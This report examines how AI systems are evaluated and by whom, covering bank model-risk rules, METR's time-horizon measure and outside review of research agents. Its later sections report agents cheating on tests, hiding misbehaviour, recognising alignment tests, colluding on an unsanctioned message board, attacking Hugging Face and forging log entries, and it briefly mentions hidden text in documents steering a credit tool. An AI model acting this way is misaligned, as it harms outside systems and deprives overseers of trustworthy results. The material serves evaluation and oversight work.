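The validators can be the bank's own employees. The traditional safeguard is that they did not build the model and do not profit from its approval. The 2026 guidance puts less weight on the validators' place in the organisation and more on the rigour of their review, though it still warns about conflicting incentives between developers and validators. Internal auditors generally check whether the bank validates its models properly, rather than repeating the validation themselves. A model can therefore go through development, validation and audit without anyone outside the bank testing it.

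Internal validators have some advantages over outsiders because they can see every loan file, talk to the analysts and, if they have enough standing, stop a launch. But they work for the bank, and the agencies define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, such as losses and bad business decisions. If the bank earns $8,000 on a repaid loan and loses $60,000 on a default, it makes financial sense to refuse seven sound applicants to avoid one default. A validator could competently protect the bank's money and still care too little about those seven people.

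### Language models are outside the American guidance

The bank's credit tool is a generative model because it drafts text. The agencies expressly exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", from the 2026 guidance. Their definition of a model would also fit the tool badly, because it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, and the tool produces a written recommendation.

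Suppose a bank's language model reads an applicant's accounts and passes the figures to a scorecard. The scorecard is in scope, and its validators have to consider the quality of its inputs, so they have good reason to check the figures. If the language model instead writes its recommendation without a scorecard, the guidance does not cover it at all, even though the bank depends on it more.

The agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for anything the guidance leaves out, including these tools. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticises this approach because it leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. In April, the agencies planned to ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic models, which suggests they had not settled on an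 answer.

Even where the guidance applies, it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is therefore less likely to apply to a small lender's generative credit tool, because of both the lender's size and the type of tool. One argument for sparing small banks is that a full validation could cost them more than a simple model is worth. That argument is weaker for a tool that a vendor has sold to hundreds of small banks, because the same error could affect borrowers at all of them.

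European law does not fill this gap with outside evaluators. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a consumer credit tool will assess it internally. The UK uses skilled-person reviews for particular cases, not as a routine check on every tool.

### Outside reviewers in the Emirates

Outside review is more common in financial supervision than in laws written for AI. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in the jurisdictions they studied. Ninety provided for self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some offering both. The provisions for independent review came mostly from financial supervision or data protection rules. In India, for example, a committee has proposed independent audits of AI in financial services, but they are not yet required.

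The United Arab Emirates has gone further in both fields. In February 2026, its central bank published a guidance note for the financial institutions it licenses. According to Schwab and colleagues, the note calls for qualified external parties to review the cybersecurity of outside AI providers every year. They regard this as ordinary supplier management, extended to AI because banks now buy AI from suppliers. The reviewer might find that a vendor stores applicants' bank statements insecurely, but has no particular reason to check whether the vendor's tool misreads them.

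The rest of the note deals more directly with decisions about customers. Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* describes the note's principles as non-binding, though they set clear expectations. Banks should keep an inventory of AI models, test them periodically for bias, and take responsibility for the results even when a vendor supplies the tool. Customers can ask for a human review and challenge a decision. A system may operate without human involvement only in low-risk, non-material processes, so a bank that let its tool approve or refuse loans on its own would struggle to follow the note. Plenitude Consulting's *CBUAE Issues New AI and ML Guidance for Financial Institutions* (2026) adds that the central bank expects AI governance to align with its existing standards for models. American supervisors have instead kept generative AI separate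 from their model standards.

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own laws, regulates AI systems through its data protection rules. Regulation 10, introduced in 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. According to Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, a bank that buys such a system is the "deployer" and the vendor is the "operator". Both must be able to produce evidence that they meet the applicable audit and certification requirements.

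The strictest rule covers high-risk processing, which includes adopting new technology that materially increases the risk to people's data rights. A tool that reads mortgage applicants' bank statements could well qualify. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) reports that companies may use a system commercially for such processing only if the data protection commissioner has set audit and certification requirements and the system meets them. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) lists several alternative conditions, including that the commissioner has set such requirements or that the company has appointed an officer responsible for the system. On that reading, a bank might avoid certification by appointing the officer, which would make the rule much weaker.

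In January 2026, Mayer Brown was still waiting for the certification requirements. The DIFC has since produced a framework under which the commissioner accredits the bodies that certify systems, and Schwab and colleagues consider it the most explicit arrangement for third-party certification in their sample. An accredited certifier is more independent than a bank's own validator. But Regulation 10 is about personal data, so certification may focus more on whether the tool is secure, fair and transparent than on whether it can distinguish a one-off property sale from profit. A tool that reads only company accounts may also process little personal data.

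The DIFC may also come to rely on certificates issued elsewhere. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* (2026) describes a proposed Regulation 11, whose consultation closed in July, that would let the commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. In November, an advisory committee proposed a protocol with three risk tiers. It would let companies count credentials such as the EU's CE marking, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify towards the DIFC's requirements, according to Akin's *DIFC Proposes AI Adequacy Protocol Shaping AI Governance And Opens Stakeholder Survey* (2026).

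Recognizing foreign credentials would save companies from repeating work, and the protocol would still require them to identify anything a credential did not cover. But credentials differ in who does the assessment. The provider of a consumer credit tool, for example, can obtain CE marking by assessing the tool itself. If Dubai accepted that marking without checking who did the assessment, a company could satisfy a rule designed around outside certifiers without using one.

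### Where the method strains

Model risk management works best when a bank can examine a model's design and later check its predictions against outcomes. A bank that uses a vendor's language model may not be able to do either.

The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but it still expects a bank to understand a vendor model's design and development data and to monitor its results. This is difficult even with a scorecard, and harder with a credit tool built on a language model. The tool's vendor has often licensed the language model from another company, so the vendor may not know what was in the training data either, and the bank has no direct contract with the model's developer.

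The guidance suggests comparing a model with others as a partial substitute. The bank could give the same accounts to models from two developers and have an analyst examine every file on which they disagree. This will catch many mistakes without requiring an analyst to review every file, but it will miss those that both models make.

The agencies also advise banks to look at risk across all their models, because several can depend on the same data or assumptions. This advice matters more with a general-purpose model than it did with scorecards. If a bank uses one model to analyse credit, screen for fraud and summarise complaints, a single fault could lead it to refuse an applicant, flag the applicant's account and then misreport the applicant's complaint. Validating each use separately would probably not reveal this combined effect.

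#### When the vendor changes the model

A bank decides when to change its own scorecard, but a vendor may update a language model on its own schedule. The bank can protect itself by keeping a fixed set of past applications with checked answers and testing each new version on them before analysts use it.

An unchanged error rate is not enough to approve the new version, because it may make different errors. Suppose the old and new versions each misread 12 of 400 files, a rate of 3%. If only four of the misread files are the same, the update has fixed eight errors and introduced eight others. Analysts who had learned to double-check leases, where the old version was weak, might now miss mistakes about tax. Validators should therefore read the new failures and tell the analysts about them.

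#### When there is no single right answer

Validators can compare a scorecard's number with an outcome, but they have no single correct text to compare with an analyst tool's summary, because two good analysts may write quite different summaries of the same accounts. They can still check separately whether each figure appears in the accounts, whether the calculations are right, whether the summary leaves out anything important, and whether the recommendation follows.

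For instance, a tool might report that a bakery's income rose from $2 million to $2.4 million. Both figures match the accounts and the subtraction is correct, but if $400,000 of the second figure came from selling a building, the bakery's ordinary business has not grown. A program that matches figures would pass this summary, so an experienced analyst has to read at least a sample of the summaries. To check the final recommendation, two analysts could judge the file independently without seeing the tool's draft. If they often disagree with each other, the validator should not treat every disagreement with the tool as an error.

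#### When the bank never learns the outcome

Suppose the bank uses the tool for 1,000 applications, approves 700 and refuses 300. If 35 of the approved borrowers default, the bank can compare that 5% default rate with the rate it expected, but it cannot observe how many of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. Even if the tool were wrong about a third of those applicants, the usual comparison of predictions with outcomes would look the same.

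This problem is older than language models. To reduce it, analysts can reconsider a random sample of refusals without the tool's draft, and credit records may show whether some refused applicants later repaid other lenders. Both methods cost money, and the bank has no commercial reason to reopen these decisions. An outsider is therefore most useful for this part of the evaluation, as with the airline's refused refunds.

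### Medicine checks the product first

When AI counts as part of a medical device, an outside assessor often has to examine the product before anyone can sell it. A hospital buying such a product therefore starts with evidence that a bank buying a credit tool usually lacks.

The hospital still needs to test the tool itself. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point to well-documented differences between the data developers use to build clinical AI and the data it is used on in practice. A tool that reliably finds tumours on one hospital's new scanners may miss them on another's old ones, and the outside assessor may have seen results only from the new ones.

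Hospitals have one advantage over banks in finding errors. If a tool wrongly clears a patient, the patient may eventually return still ill, perhaps too late for the best treatment, and the hospital can then trace what the tool missed. Wrongly refused loans are harder for a bank to spot, because a business that closes after a wrong refusal looks to the bank much like one it was right to refuse.

### What can a finance benchmark tell a bank?

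Public benchmarks can help a bank decide which tools to try. For example, the testing company Vals AI has one in which models answer an analyst's questions using the public filings of American companies. A model that cannot find a figure in a well-organised filing is a poor choice for a credit desk. A model that does well on the benchmark may still struggle with a local bakery's accounts, which may consist of scanned pages, a tax return and a spreadsheet in which someone has typed over the formulas. The banking benchmark used for support agents is even less relevant to the bank's needs, since it tests whether an agent follows rules about customers' cards and accounts.

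Tests based on past companies are also less reliable when the model's training data includes what happened to them. For example, a new model asked to assess the 2021 accounts of a company that collapsed in 2023 could recommend against the loan because its training data covered the collapse, information no analyst had in 2021. Removing the company's name helps, but distinctive figures can still identify it. The private accounts of small borrowers are safer test material, as are applications submitted after the model's training ended.

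Those accounts are confidential, however, so the bank may be unable to send them to an outside evaluator or put them in a public benchmark. It could let the evaluator work on its premises, or supply invented accounts that contain the same kinds of difficulty. Invented accounts are easier to share, but they will include only the difficulties that somebody thought of.

A correct answer also does not show that an analyst could verify it. If the tool says that a borrower's debt is $310,000, the analyst needs to know which page that figure came from. An evaluator can check a sample of the tool's references and record how many lead to the right figure. A wrong page reference may be worse than none, because it makes the claim look checked. The evaluator should also test whether the tool puts one applicant's information into another's file, which a benchmark with one company per question cannot reveal.

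### Do the analysts catch the mistakes?

The bank's main safeguard is the analyst's sign-off, so an evaluation that tests only the tool leaves that safeguard untested. An accurate tool could make analysts worse at their job if, after months of correct drafts, they stop checking the drafts against the accounts.

An evaluator could measure how often analysts miss the tool's mistakes by planting realistic errors in some of its drafts. Suppose 50 of 500 drafts contain a planted error and the analysts catch 30, missing 40%. If the tool makes a serious mistake in 6% of its real drafts and the analysts miss those at the same rate, 2.4% of files will still contain one after review. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often analysts make serious mistakes without the tool. If they do so in 4% of files, the tool probably helps, but if they do so in 1%, it has made decisions worse.

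The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, or the result will be misleading. The evaluator must also correct every planted error before the bank makes a decision. Analysts should know that such tests happen, but not which files contain planted errors. Knowing this will make some analysts more careful, which makes the measurement less accurate but is good for applicants.

Lin and colleagues warn against treating data collected for monitoring or compliance as if it had been designed for evaluation. The warning applies to banks, which might rely on records they already keep, such as how often analysts overrule the tool. In the paper's example, California required companies testing automated cars to report how often the automated system disengaged, but the companies drove on different roads in different conditions, so a lower rate did not prove that a car was safer. Crash counts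 likewise mean little without the number of miles driven.

The same reasoning applies to the bank, although Lin and colleagues did not study one. If analysts overrule the tool in 2% of cases, the tool may be very good or the analysts may have stopped reading. One branch may report 40 errors and another ten because the first handled four times as many applications, or because its staff are more willing to report problems. These records are useful for deciding where to look, and a sudden change in them deserves an explanation, but they cannot replace a test in which the evaluator knows the right answers.

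### Reviewing the bank as well as its tool

Some causes of failure are easier to find by asking people how they work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) set out a method for this, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. They borrow the term "assurance" from accounting to describe a review of both a system's results and the process that produced them. They see audits as more focused on results after deployment and on finding fault. Brundage and colleagues' broader definition of an audit would cover much of this kind of review.

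The method has four parts. A table of responsibilities sets out who should be involved at each stage, from deciding that a system is worth having to monitoring it in use. The reviewer then interviews the people concerned, including leaders, developers, users and affected communities. A "maturity matrix" lists good practice for each stage, and the reviewer rates the system against it using the interviews and evidence such as data and test results. Finally, a report template turns the ratings into recommendations.

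At the bank, an interviewer might learn that the vendor notifies the purchasing department of every model update, but the department does not tell the validators. Or an analyst might say that her target is 40 files a day, which leaves 12 minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. No test of the model would reveal either problem. Interviews with affected people could be just as useful, since a refused applicant may know that the bank relied on an out-of-date figure.

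Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. One tags business documents at a large private company, and the other helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. The second is more like the credit tool, because its users are not the people who need housing. The researchers also interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and can identify problems specific to each system. They also learned that the method needs to be flexible and that the timing of a review matters.

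This evidence is encouraging but thin. Kim and colleagues applied their own method in both trials, so the trials do not show whether other reviewers would reach the same ratings. They also did not try to show that a better process leads to better results, which they say would take long-term studies in several fields. A bank could have excellent documents and still use a tool that misreads leases. The method includes a check of results to guard against this, but the reviewer still needs someone who can test the tool on real accounts.

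Kim and colleagues define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A bank's own validation department might meet that definition, so anyone who wants a reviewer from outside the bank should say so in the contract.

### The credit tool, from purchase to review

The bank in the running example might combine these methods as follows. These steps go beyond American guidance, which does not cover the tool.

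1. Before the purchase, the credit department writes down what the tool is for, which loans it may be used on and which decisions stay with analysts. The purchasing team asks the vendor for its test results and the name of the underlying model. It also negotiates advance notice of updates, the right to keep the old version for a while, and permission for an outside evaluator to test the tool. The bank has most bargaining power at this point.
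2. The validators enter the tool in the bank's inventory, even if they file it separately from the scorecards. They record which other systems use the same underlying model.
3. Before launch, validators who did not choose the tool run it on several hundred past applications, including the untidy ones. They check figures, references and omissions, and repeat some files to see whether the recommendation changes. Security staff test whether text hidden in an applicant's documents can influence the draft.
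4. For the first few months, analysts judge a random share of applications before they see the tool's draft. The validators compare these decisions with those made with its help, and plant errors in some drafts to see how many the analysts catch.
5. Once the tool is in general use, the credit department tracks complaints, overruled drafts and defaults, and passes anything unusual to the validators. Whenever the vendor updates the model, the validators rerun the fixed set of applications before the analysts switch to the new version.
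6. Once a year, or sooner if the bank gives the tool a new use, an outside evaluator draws a random sample of refusals and has experienced analysts reconsider them without the tool. The evaluator compares the results for different groups of applicants and interviews the analysts, away from their managers. Internal auditors check whether the bank acted on the last report.

The outside evaluator does a fairly small share of this work, so all but the smallest banks should be able to afford it. Small lenders that use the same vendor could split the cost of testing the product. The evaluator should report to the bank's board or its supervisor as well as to the credit department, because the credit department chose the tool and will not want to hear that the tool has been turning away good customers.

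## How are long-horizon research agents evaluated, and by whom?

A research agent works for hours or days without anyone approving each step, whereas the bank's analysts sign each decision. An early mistake can spoil all the later work, and the agent may exceed its permissions long before anyone notices.

Developers often use these agents internally before releasing them, and never release some of them, so outsiders often cannot buy access. Outside evaluators can test released agents on long tasks, check a developer's claims if it gives them access, or investigate after an agent has caused problems. METR, the nonprofit that evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, does a large share of this work.

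### How a time horizon works

METR's best-known measure rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time people need for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
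2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.
3. It runs the agent six times on each task, with a limit on time and on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
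5. It finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t)),

where t is the human time in minutes, and a and b come from the agent's results. At 50% the exponent is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). If a = 4 and b = 0.5, the horizon is 2^8 = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same curve reaches 80% only for tasks that take people about 37 minutes. A developer who wants to leave an agent alone should care more about the 37 minutes than the four hours.

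A four-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes human experts, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. An agent with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every four-hour task, because results vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

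METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite measure of success, which research often lacks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Why the measure strains

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. At six runs per task, each agent has 30 results on tasks of that length. METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

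Estimates of shorter horizons are also imprecise. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR revised the test. METR corrected a calculation error in March, so these figures are no longer current, but they show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of tasks.

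The human completion times add further uncertainty, because METR treats them as exact and leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Even the trend in time horizons needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

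#### Three answers for one model

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June ran into a worse problem. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
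| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three ways of scoring runs in which the agent cheated are flawed. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, can underrate an agent that might have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overrates the agent, and leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the resulting figures robust. It still reached its main conclusion, that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI, the model's developer.

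Evaluators have to look for cheating even when a score seems plausible. GPT-5.4 first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but OpenAI notes that the estimate fell to about six after human reviewers removed the runs in which it cheated.

Test results also depend on how many tokens the agent is allowed to use. In cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A developer can afford far more tokens for its own agent than most outside evaluators can, so an outside test may understate what the agent does in actual use.

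A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. In 52% of the samples with this warning, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised that its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the comparison samples. It still answered correctly, but a test cannot easily show how it behaves when it sees no sign of being tested.

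#### The November update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest tests of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks much longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but judgement lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

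These tasks are closer to what a research agent has to do, since research involves deciding which experiments are worth running. But because a program cannot score a research idea, METR's staff had to judge the designs, and other experts might have been more or less generous.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A time horizon measures what an agent can do, but a developer also needs to know how often the agent will do something it should not, such as attack a computer outside the laboratory. Long runs are expensive, so an evaluator may have only a few from which to estimate this.

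Suppose the research agent completes 30 three-day runs and stays within its limits every time. If it breaks them in a fraction p of all such runs, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 10%. If the developer then makes 1,000 such runs, the evaluator could not rule out as many as 95 violations.

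If n runs are all clean, they rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 clean runs, as with the airline's conversations, but here those runs take 900 days of agent time. Many agents can run at once, but someone then has to check what they did, which can be thousands of steps per run. Short tests would miss some failures because they take days to develop.

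UK AISI's cyber testing suggests that rates of this size are realistic. It reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. An evaluator who ran an agent with that rate only 30 times would have about an 8% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Thirty runs on five tasks provide less evidence than 30 runs on 30 tasks. If agents can influence one another, a thousand of them may fail together. A thousand runs without a failure from isolated agents would not show how they behave as a group.

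### What do developers claim, and what have outsiders found?

Developers have more data on their own agents than any evaluator, and two developers publish measures of how much research their agents do. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise that work. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.

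OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A company can fairly call such a system useful, but these results are not yet evidence that it can work alone for days.

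In an outside check published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. They know the questions better than anyone, though they may prefer their own answers. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results fit METR's finding that judgement lags behind coding.

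Company data can also count against the more dramatic forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that figures from OpenAI and Google on their staff's use of AI show agents completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. The length of tasks that agents could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's real work also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Real work is better evidence of usefulness than well-defined test tasks. But staff decide which tasks to give the agents, so a change in their choices could shift the figures even if the agents stayed the same.

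#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check of research automation so far was METR's review at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the work.

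METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. It was unsure about both. Its main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

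Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure. They said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR took this figure from interviews and informal polls. People may overrate the help they get, and even a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

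METR could see results for models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. An evaluator without inside access might therefore have missed the acceleration.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of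 catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public statement was defensible if Anthropic trusted its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim without the private report, whereas the bank's evaluator could compare a vendor's claim with real loan files.

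### When the test causes the harm

Testing a chatbot seldom harms anyone but the tester, but an agent with tools can damage real systems during a test, and this happened more than once in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the computers of three organisations during misconfigured hacking exercises that the organisations had not agreed to take part in.

The attack on Hugging Face also began with an evaluation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, intending to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be looking more for information about how the test scored them than for the answers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment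 problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the security footage of the theft.

The test contributed to this behaviour. Its designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the way the task required. A broken task in a coding benchmark mostly distorts the score, but these impossible tasks gave agents a reason to search widely for ways to cheat, and they found each other while searching.

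The agents started the main message board on 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. An evaluator who stopped after one day would have recorded agents exchanging messages but no attack.

### How METR investigated the attack

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. The original plan was for them to spend two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and gave them more data, bringing the totals to six days and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators say both return visits substantially deepened their understanding of the incident, so a report based on the first two days would have been considerably weaker.

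They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves either, but could ask for more data.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. Readers of the report can therefore learn a good deal about how the agents behaved but very little about whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

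#### Using an agent to investigate agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had agents do most of the reading. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the attackers. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and in one case did not state explicitly that a plainly malicious action was malicious.

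The investigators say they can't rule out that their own agents misled them. The original records also had gaps, and the attacking agents had created false entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The false entries the investigators found were small and obvious, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to find. An evaluator could reduce this problem by having agents from a different developer check a random sample, though those agents might share some of the same faults.

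#### Money, ties and editorial control

METR took no payment, as usual, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after an incident. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes another report, in which METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with such staff.

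These disclosures are more useful than simply claiming independence, but there are few alternative evaluators. NPR quotes an estimate that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. When the same small group measures agents' abilities, checks developers' claims and investigates incidents, a mistaken assumption can affect all three. Government institutes could provide a second opinion, but their shared guidance is incomplete. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science plans to agree on further practices, particularly for agents.

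### Should outsiders review an agent before the developer uses it?

The Hugging Face attack is a strong argument for starting external evaluations before release. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to put into production, which supports auditing whole companies and not only their public products.

Developers also learn about misbehaviour from monitoring, and outsiders need the monitoring records to interpret what they see. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour. If a later model shows less of this behaviour, it may have become more trustworthy or better at avoiding detection. METR argues that an ordinary pre-release test cannot show which is true, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

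#### Secrecy

Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the missing details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could make the risks worse by showing rivals what to do.

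This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but a weak one against giving evaluators access, since Anthropic gave METR access. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers could see how much they had to take on trust. They still cannot check the reasoning, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access would help more than a longer public summary.

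#### Cost and delay

A standard time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and a developer in a hurry may allow less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before its release, though a voluntary standard for such evaluations says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

Waiting 20 business days before every internal use would slow a developer considerably. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and pausing that long after each would have taken 12 weeks in total. Evaluators could start on earlier versions during training, as some already do, but the final version may behave differently.

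#### The hazard of testing

More testing also creates more chances for an agent to cause harm. OpenAI had switched off its filters for cyberattacks in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an outside organisation might run the same test on computers less secure than OpenAI's.

A second person can often catch misconfiguration before a run starts by checking what the agent could connect to, which credentials it could find, whether the tasks are possible and who can stop it. That review might take days instead of weeks, and it requires sharing far fewer secrets than a study of how the model works.

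For the research agent in the running example, the developer could reasonably start with such a review and save the longer one for a new model or much wider permissions. It could then limit the agent to short runs and a few permissions at first, and extend both as the monitoring records accumulate. The outsiders should choose which of those records to read, as with the airline's conversations.

Some failures will still occur. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations after serious incidents, covering both what the agents did and what in their training caused it. The developer should agree to such an investigation, including who sets the questions, before it first uses the agent, because after an attack it will have strong reasons to leave out questions about its own safeguards.

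## When does a result from one deployment hold for another?

Suppose a second airline wants to buy the support agent that the first airline uses. The first airline paid an outside evaluator, who found that the agent rarely invents policies and resists most attempts to talk it into giving refunds. The second airline would like to rely on that report instead of paying for its own.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a rule that a finding about one setting, user population or version does not automatically hold for another, because a system's performance and risks can change with its configuration, its operating context and the organisation that uses it. For the same reason, they would reassess a system after a significant change to the technology around the model.

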